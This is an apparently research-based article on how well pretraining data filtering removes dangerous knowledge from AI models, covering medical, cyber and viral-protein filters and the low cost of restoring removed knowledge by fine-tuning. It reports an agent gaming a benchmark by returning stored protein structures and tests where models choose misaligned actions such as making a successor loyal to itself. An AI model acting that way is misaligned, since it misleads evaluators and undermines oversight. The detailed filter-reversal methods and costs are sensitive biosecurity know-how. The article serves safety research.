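At 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

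Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending the trend below the sizes they trained. It is safer to read it as "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

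The slowdown also has no fixed value. Suppose that medical loss falls with compute C as C^(−α) for unfiltered models and more slowly, as C^(−β), for filtered ones. The slowdown then grows as

C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, a training run 100 times larger has 10 times the slowdown. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models if the trend continues beyond 1.8 billion parameters.

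Loss on medical text overstates how well this method works, because the filtered models were never trained to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also asked their largest models medical questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' free answers to common health queries to be 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering harmed the free answers less.

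Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the amount of text this took with the amount needed after RMU, a leading unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a model took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much effort.

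The last figure is much less impressive than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering documents. The studies compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The amount of text each filter removed may also matter. Rathi and Radford set their document filter to balance precision and recall, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. If that difference matters, a document filter's durability depends heavily on how much harmless text its developer is willing to lose.

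### Wrong labels and stricter thresholds

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels about 11 per cent of the time. To see how much such errors matter, they made the classifier worse on purpose by flipping some of its decisions at random, then trained models on the resulting text. If a classifier has accuracy a and the researchers flip a share r of its decisions, its new error rate is

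error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a token classifier is 89 per cent accurate, flipping one in ten of its decisions raises its error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective when the classifier was good to begin with, but made little difference when it was already poor. Most of the benefit of a token filter therefore depends on the last few points of accuracy, which are usually the hardest to gain.

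Random flips simplify real errors. They leave medical words scattered across every kind of document, whereas a classifier that cannot process a language or misses a branch of the subject leaves whole passages intact. A model might learn more from one intact passage than from the same number of words spread over a thousand pages. Two real classifiers with the same error rate could therefore lead to models that learn very different amounts.

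A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes anything faintly suspicious. Suppose a collection has 5 billion medical tokens and 95 billion others. A moderate threshold that removes 90 per cent of the medical tokens and 2 per cent of the rest leaves 500 million medical tokens among 93 billion others. A strict one that removes 99.5 per cent of the medical tokens and 40 per cent of the rest leaves 25 million among 57 billion. The strict threshold therefore leaves a twentieth as much medical text as the moderate one, but well over half as much of everything else.

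Rathi and Radford found that strict filtering with a poor classifier works if the model is large enough. The filtering lowered performance on every subject, but larger models learned enough from the remaining text to make up much of the loss outside medicine. A developer with a poor classifier can therefore still make a model safer by filtering strictly and using a bigger training run to recover much of the lost performance.

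This remedy depends on large models learning a lot from little text, and the same ability could defeat the filter. Rathi and Radford worry that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that slip through, or from a few examples found with a search tool. Filtering would then work better as models grow to some size, and worse beyond it. They saw no reversal in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and call for studies of models with more than about 7 billion. Leading models are far larger. Kimi K3, the Chinese model discussed below, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models of O'Brien and colleagues.

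Labels could also become harder to obtain. Rathi and Radford took theirs from models much more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of a leading model has no stronger model to get labels from. Token filtering may have an advantage in this case. When the researchers trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one, the token classifier became more accurate than the weak one it learned from, while the document classifier became less accurate. Token classifiers also worked nearly as well when they learned from labels for whole documents. Neither result helps with text whose importance nobody has recognised. The classifier finds tokens about medicine, but some of the tokens that most improve a model's medical ability may be about something else.

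### A filtered model on release

Companies that sell AI models seldom publish comparisons like these. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model. Biderman told the magazine that the large companies could all do this but are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

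Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, was more forthcoming in October 2026, when it announced that it had curbed the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the work in detail. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, and it traced the improvement to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more selective text. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

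It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

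The removals doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they reduced the unfiltered version's lead of 57.2 percentage points over K3 by only about a sixth.

Even this effect may be partly luck. All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If there were only 21 tasks, the removals lowered the score by just two tasks. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, two equally skilled models would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in three. The test may have had 42 tasks or another multiple of 21, which would make the drop more convincing. The gap between K3 and the released model is too large to be luck even with 21 tasks.

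Moonshot said it did not want open-weight models to advance the limits of hacking ability, and argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit from open models, for example when they check old code that nobody else has time to review. Maier takes this argument seriously but notes that 81 per cent is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

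Moonshot's test also put K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek's open-weight model, but results elsewhere differ. Cognition, an American company that makes coding tools, ran both models on a test called ExploitBench. Its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports 74.7 per cent for Kimi and 31.1 per cent for a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so Kimi was far ahead of a main open-weight rival on that test even after the removals.

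### Where the remaining 81 per cent came from

There are at least four possible explanations for the remaining skill. Moonshot's test may have been too easy. The skill may already have been present in K3. Moonshot may have missed some of the security material. Or the model may have learned to hack from general training in programming and long tasks, much as dioxin forms from harmless ingredients.

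Cognition's results help to separate these because it builds its own models by training Kimi K3 further. They therefore share a parent with K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot continued training K3 instead of starting again. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents the first of the other two as a coding model. For its successor, SWE-2.1, Cognition used a much wider range of tasks, including some in cybersecurity. The table gives its scores in per cent:

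| Model trained from Kimi K3 | Security tasks in later training | ExploitBench | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | None described | 36.1 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed by Moonshot | 74.7 | 59.7 | 19.9 |
| SWE-2.1 | Included | 80.0 | 50.0 | 41.3 |

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes. Terminal-Bench tests practical tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer, and FrontierCode tests programming.

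The test being easy cannot be the main explanation, since K3.1 Pro also did well on ExploitBench, which Moonshot did not design. Cognition has a commercial interest in how its own models compare with Kimi, but that gives it no obvious reason to overstate Kimi's score.

The skill was not ready for use in K3 either. K3 solved only a third of Moonshot's tasks, and SWE-2, after further training in programming, scored about half as much as K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench. Something in the later training of K3.1 Pro must have added the skill or brought it out. K3 may also have been an unusually weak starting point. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's poor results to an American official's allegation that Moonshot had trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If Fable declined to help with hacking, its outputs would have taught K3 little about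 hacking. A perfect filter would not have lowered K3.1 Pro's score to K3's 33.3 per cent, because the newer model had also improved at many other things.

The table gives some support to the general-training explanation. K3.1 Pro scored lower than SWE-2 on FrontierCode but more than twice as high on Terminal-Bench, and its hacking score was in line with its Terminal-Bench result. Exploiting a flaw takes many rounds of trying commands, reading the results and changing the plan, which is closer to Terminal-Bench than to writing good code. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task with much more computation than before, and some of these tasks could have taught it to persist in this way without mentioning security.

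SWE-2.1 had security tasks in its training and scored 5.3 points higher than K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench. This is a small advantage, equal to about two of the 41 tasks that NIST says ExploitBench contains. The two models also differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure the effect of the security tasks.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of general skill from that of security material Moonshot missed, because K3.1 Pro may have had more of both than SWE-2. Testing a series of versions with increasingly strict removals could separate them. If the score kept falling, missed material would be the more likely source, and if it levelled off, general training would be. Friedrich and colleagues ran this kind of check on their image model, and most of its unsafe output remained with the stricter filter.

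Even that series would not change K3's own pretraining. K3 was presumably pretrained on a lot of text about operating systems and their weaknesses before Moonshot removed anything, and later training could have taught it to use that material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training and targeted facts more than a skill, so Moonshot's result does not contradict theirs. To learn how their approach would affect a model's hacking ability, someone would have to pretrain a model of K3's size from scratch without the security text, then give it the same later training as K3.1 Pro.

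## How removed knowledge can return after training

Sorting waste at one entrance protects a furnace only if all the waste enters there. This is nearly true at a waste plant, because refuse has to go through the hopper to reach the grate. But information can still reach an AI model after the developer has filtered the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learns that way. The other routes only add information to the model's input. A user can paste in text, the surrounding system can fetch documents, and many models can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that analyses proteins. A company that runs its own model can monitor all these routes, but whoever downloads an open-weight model controls them for that copy.

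Filtering training data can make removed knowledge hard to restore through fine-tuning, but a prompt can still supply it. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they answered about as well as an unfiltered model when the prompt contained the missing facts.

Fine-tuning is also routine. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and developers made 253 of them, about one in five, by fine-tuning an existing model. The most common starting point was ESM-2, a family of protein models. Some researchers add viral data because protein models often handle viral proteins badly. *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes*, a 2025 article in *PeerJ*, presents fine-tuning as a remedy. Someone who fine-tunes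 a model on viral data may therefore be doing ordinary research.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. It can help researchers estimate, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. Such a model might also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers have sometimes used this filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

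Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026) tested this safeguard by training ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 per cent of the collection. A wider filter removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei), and another removed proteins from all viruses. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, bringing the total removed to 4.8 per cent of the collection. Because the database records which organism each protein came from, these filters had few of the labelling problems of a text filter. The experiment therefore comes close to testing filtering that misses very little.

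At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the effect on the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid is

filtered probability / unfiltered probability = e^(−0.161) ≈ 0.85

On average, the filtered model gave the correct answer a probability about 15 per cent lower. The narrowest filter lowered it by about 10 per cent, although it removed only 1/42 as many proteins. On non-viral proteins, the change was less than 1 per cent at every size.

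Filtering had a larger effect on viral proteins in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, which other scientists had measured in the laboratory. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, about a third as much. On non-viral proteins, the score rose by almost the same amount, 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

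Most of the damage was in one family of viruses, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. Among families with at least 20 proteins in the test, it accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the largest model's total loss of performance in filling in hidden amino acids. It also had a large effect on the mutation test, where the average score fell by 0.124 over all 31 sets of viral measurements but by 0.342 over the six sets from Retroviridae. Without those six sets, the average fall was about 0.07. The nine sets from the influenza family fell by only 0.018.

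The unfiltered models were better at Retroviridae than at any other viral family, so filtering had more knowledge to remove. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering generally caused larger losses in families that the unfiltered model had learned well. A developer who tested this filter only on HIV, a retrovirus, would overrate it, and one who tested it only on influenza might conclude that it had no effect.

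### The price of undoing a filter

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. They measured the computing in exaFLOPs, each a billion billion arithmetic operations, and priced it at $4 an hour for an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The table shows how much computing each model needed to recover its ability to fill in hidden amino acids. The costs for the two smaller models were calculated at the same hourly price.

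| Parameters | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, which here is one amino acid. By this rule, pretraining the largest model on 315 billion tokens took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, so undoing the filter took at most 0.4 per cent as much computing. Recovering the ability to rank mutations took even less, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, and cost about $16 to $24.

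Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring removed knowledge could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Part of the increase comes from computing, since the 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Larger models also needed more viral data to recover because filtering had left them further behind, even though they improved faster with each step of fine-tuning. If cost grew only in proportion to size, restoring a 300-billion-parameter model would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, and more if the amount of data needed kept rising too.

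The recovery was also thorough. After the same further training on laboratory measurements, the restored and unfiltered models scored within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations. The restored models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone who wanted the viral ability.

The largest filtered model regained some of its ability on viral mutations when the researchers trained it only on measurements from non-viral proteins. Its score rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered model, though only 33 per cent on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so filtering still left a difference. But a user could regain part of the lost ability using only data that the filter would have allowed.

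These results come from one family of models, with one training run for each combination of model size and filter. They concern predictions about viral proteins, and nobody has established how a change in those predictions relates to the ability to cause harm. The price does not include the work of finding and preparing the data, although Maiwald and colleagues point out that most relevant protein data is public.

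Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter O'Brien and colleagues applied to language models would cost less than $100. Four of the fine-tuning runs in the O'Brien study took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours in all. Maiwald and colleagues allow 10 chip-hours for one run, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. They add that this assumes a suitable set of text is already available, and that some people who might try it lack the skill.

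When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the original study, co-author Stephen Casper made a much stronger claim, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The two accounts disagree more about what counts as strong resistance than about the experiment. Ten thousand steps is a long attack compared with the few hundred that defeated earlier safeguards, but it still costs less than renting one chip for a day. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted this $50 attack fairly well, so a complete reversal could cost more. An attack ten times as long would cost about $500.

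### What remained in a genome model

Two studies in 2025 used fine-tuning to test the data filtering in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The studies show what fine-tuning added but not whether it restored everything that filtering had removed, because nobody outside the development team could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version. Maiwald and colleagues later made that kind of comparison with their protein models.

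Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Before fine-tuning, Evo 2's median perplexity on these viruses was 3.84, little better than guessing.

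Fine-tuning lowered the figure to 2.16 for the 110 viruses, but only to 3.55 for 12 others that the model had not been trained on. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73 on the same 12, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of the measured improvement was therefore on sequences that whoever did the fine-tuning already had.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies. They measured the chance that a model ranks a mutation that helps evasion above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, although this virus was not in its training data. EVEscape, a specialised public tool, scored 0.8. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 reads at once, which may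 have reduced its performance.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how far new knowledge spreads between related viruses. When they fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus, it learned to predict the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. This took 50 steps and 0.72 chip-hours, or about $3 at the price Maiwald and colleagues used. Knowledge spread much less well between genera, the next level of biological classification. In one family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on the missing genus by about 20 per cent, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

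In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that removing only some viral families from the training data made the 650-million-parameter model worse mainly on those families. Filtering out a single species may therefore achieve little if data on its close relatives is easy to find, while filtering out the whole family leaves an attacker with less related data to use.

Wei and colleagues also looked for knowledge that was already in Evo 2. A model's internal signals can contain information that its ordinary output does not use. Without changing Evo 2's weights, they fitted a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of these signals, to laboratory measurements of viral mutations. The probe's ranking of other mutations scored 0.159, where 1 is perfect, which was about as good as an ESM-2 model trained without filtering. Evo 2's ordinary output had scored only 0.034 on nearly the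 same data, and the fine-tuning that raised this score to 0.164 took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116.

Some of the probe's accuracy came from the 5,600 measured mutations the researchers had fitted it to. They therefore fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model of similar size that was not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 52.8 per cent higher, which puts Llama's score at about 0.104. Llama thus reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score, and only the remaining third is evidence of something Evo 2 had learned. The margin was wider in a test of how deadly influenza strains are to mice, where Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.46 and Llama about 0.26, but that test covered only one kind of virus.

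Evo 2 may have this advantage because it learned general rules of biology. For example, a mutation that stops a protein from folding does so in both bacteria and viruses. The protein study fits this explanation, because filtering harmed predictions of how well a virus functions more than predictions of whether its proteins stay stable. A developer could not remove these rules without also removing most of what makes the model useful.

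Neither study shows that Evo 2 is dangerous. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe its predictions as too modest and unreliable to be easily turned into a weapon.

### Training a model against a subject

A filtered model has not learned the removed subject, but nothing in its training makes the subject harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi tried to change this with DETER, which adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them.

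They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

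Suppression also did much better than RMU, the method of unlearning after training. With RMU, the largest model needed only 150,000 tokens of training to regain the removed knowledge. Suppression barely affected the model's predictions of general text, but it reduced performance on questions in biology, the closest subject to medicine, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

The largest model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning with suppression as without it, but that was still only two million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number used in pretraining. At the price Maiwald and colleagues used, the computing for that much fine-tuning would cost about four cents, compared with a fifth of a cent for filtering alone.

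Predicting medical papers is easier than answering medical questions, since a model can improve a lot by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens, and the suppressed model still scored lower on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. By then, however, the suppressed model was no better protected than one whose developer had filtered individual medical tokens.

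Suppression uses the same classifier as the filter, so it can compound the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it in ordinary training, and the suppression steps do not target it. If the classifier mistakes a harmless document for a strongly medical one, the filter removes it, and the suppression steps may also train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how much these errors matter.

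The researchers also used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the rising ratios do not all come from the same setting. Their experiments covered only medicine and used models that are tiny by current standards. If the ratio kept growing with size, suppression could become a serious obstacle for larger models, but the evidence does not yet cover models that large.

### Computing, skill or data

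If computing costs so little, lasting protection has to come from the skill or the data that fine-tuning requires. Skill used to be a considerable barrier, since someone had to prepare the data, adapt the training program and fix problems. Coding agents, language models that write and run programs with little supervision, can now do much of this work.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a small trial in which Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat the Evo 2 experiment of Black and colleagues. The work took one weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses used for fine-tuning and from 3.60 to 3.09 on other viruses, though the second change was not statistically significant.

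However, Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer and could use published training code that was not available for the original study. The trial was also one person's work over a weekend, with no control group. It is good evidence that an agent can supply the biology and much of the programming, but weaker evidence that someone who knows neither field could do the same. Righetti and colleagues consider the actual danger low, because other public models already predict harmful traits of viruses better than the fine-tuned Evo 2 does.

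Agents may also be able to build a model that a developer has declined to release. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the training data for three biological tools, along with either the full paper describing each tool or only the paper's abstract. The agents had 12 hours on one chip and no internet access. All four matched a closed-source molecule design tool on its main measure. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, also matched ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein design tool. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

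No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. One got high scores by returning stored copies of known protein structures instead of generating new ones. The time limit may have been too tight, since the tool's own training code also failed within 12 hours. Matching a tool on one measure is easier than reproducing everything it can do. In 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, the researchers found signs that the agent was recalling details from its pretraining, so its success may not carry over to a tool nobody has written about.

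The full paper helped the agents only a little. For ProteinMPNN, it raised their average score from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent of the original tool's score. A developer who publishes an abstract but keeps the code and details private may therefore gain little protection. But every agent received the training data, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done without it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that controls on data deserve more study.

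One argument for treating data as the main barrier is that it can cost far more than training. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might now cost as little as $50,000. The collection of protein structures it learned from took decades to build and cost about $12 billion. Although an agent can write a training program in an afternoon, it cannot carry out the decades of laboratory measurements needed to produce such data.

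*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling such data before AI developers can obtain it. It sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. The highest contains measurements of changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous. Approved researchers would work on the most sensitive data inside secure computer systems and could not take copies away. All six people who wrote the Evo 2 study, Black and five colleagues, also helped write this proposal, so some of the same people are arguing against relying on filters and for controlling data.

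Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on an unproven assumption. They expect a model to need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, not only genetic sequences, to predict traits such as how easily a virus spreads. Some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If larger models can learn to predict dangerous traits that way too, restricting the measurements would achieve much less.

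The proposal also focuses on newly created data. The viral sequences used to restore removed knowledge to the protein models and Evo 2 are already public, so new restrictions would not make those filters harder to undo. The restrictions could help with abilities that depend on unpublished measurements. Restricting new data is like taking mercury out of new batteries, except that old batteries eventually leave people's homes, while published data can be copied indefinitely.

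Weapons text for training a language model falls somewhere in between. No one has to run a laboratory to produce it, but the useful texts may be scattered, partly secret and hard for a novice to judge. Righetti and colleagues warn that agents could also gather information now spread across the appendices of scientific papers. If agents become good at this, assembling the data could become easier, as the programming already has.

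## What filtering costs and what it does to behaviour

Developers filter more than dangerous knowledge out of training text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data among the material removed, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. Many developers also remove insults and hate speech, hoping to get a politer model. Here they are targeting a disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, such as abusing people or complying with harmful requests.

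O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model but often fails to prevent dispositions. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents doesn't learn the facts. A disposition doesn't require precise knowledge, and any model that has learned ordinary English has nearly everything it needs to write an insult. The researchers offer this as speculation to explain why their biology filter held up when two other studies in 2025 had found that removing harmful text could leave a model harder to correct or easier to misuse.

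### Models trained on abusive posts

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from zero to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups, and an automatic tool scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

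The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it generates text. They looked for a direction in those signals that separated toxic text from harmless text, and pushed the signals away from the toxic side. They also tried DPO, a common kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on ToxiGen, with each model's loss on ordinary web text in brackets. A higher loss means the model's general ability was damaged more.

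| Correction | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean one. But weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did much less damage. The benefit peaked when about 10 per cent of the training data came from 4chan, and shrank beyond that.

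Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| among all other concepts j

A value of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model trained on little abusive text may likewise represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with that of an unrelated concept, and steering then disturbs both.

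The size of the advantage varied between tests. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 with medium steering and the clean model 13.3 with strong steering, at nearly the same loss, so including the abusive posts brought no benefit there. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations left the two models almost equally toxic on ToxiGen, at 37.6 and 39.3. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 harmful requests, adding text that a program had optimised to get compliance. The attack succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model. If the two were equally resistant, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight.

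### Training on only the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied compliance with harmful requests. They scored web documents from 0 for harmless to 5 for the most harmful, and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. Safety training after pretraining brought compliance close to zero, but a little further training on school mathematics brought much of it back. The researchers therefore compared the selections after the mathematics training:

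| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten documents kept the facts but added context. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The researchers turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant declines to help, and then into lessons about why the request was harmful.

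Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise gives this some support, but keeping only the safest documents also removes a good deal of history and other factual material, and a less knowledgeable model may retain its safety training less well. The later improvements came from adding text that teaches good behaviour. Those versions also appear to have left out the raw harmful text, so the improvements are evidence for teaching good behaviour but not for keeping abuse in the training data.

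O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from this project and found that the filtered models were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than the unfiltered ones. The filtered models also produced the behaviour an attacker wanted when the prompt included several examples of it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models developed unsafe behaviour from safe training text, and that neither filtering nor rewriting prevented this.

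### Stories about AI

Training text also contains much about AI, from films about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive their developers. A model that has to act as an AI assistant could learn from such text how an AI assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each.

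For one model, the researchers used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3 per cent of the main training data. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted. For example, an AI might have the chance to make its successor loyal to itself. The scenarios came in two sets, and the added documents covered the situations in only one of them.

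| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

In this case filtering weakened a disposition, contrary to the simplest reading of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. Adding good examples weakened it much more, and combining the two did about as well as adding examples alone. The effect of the good examples lasted through fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to behave well, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The good examples also lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points.

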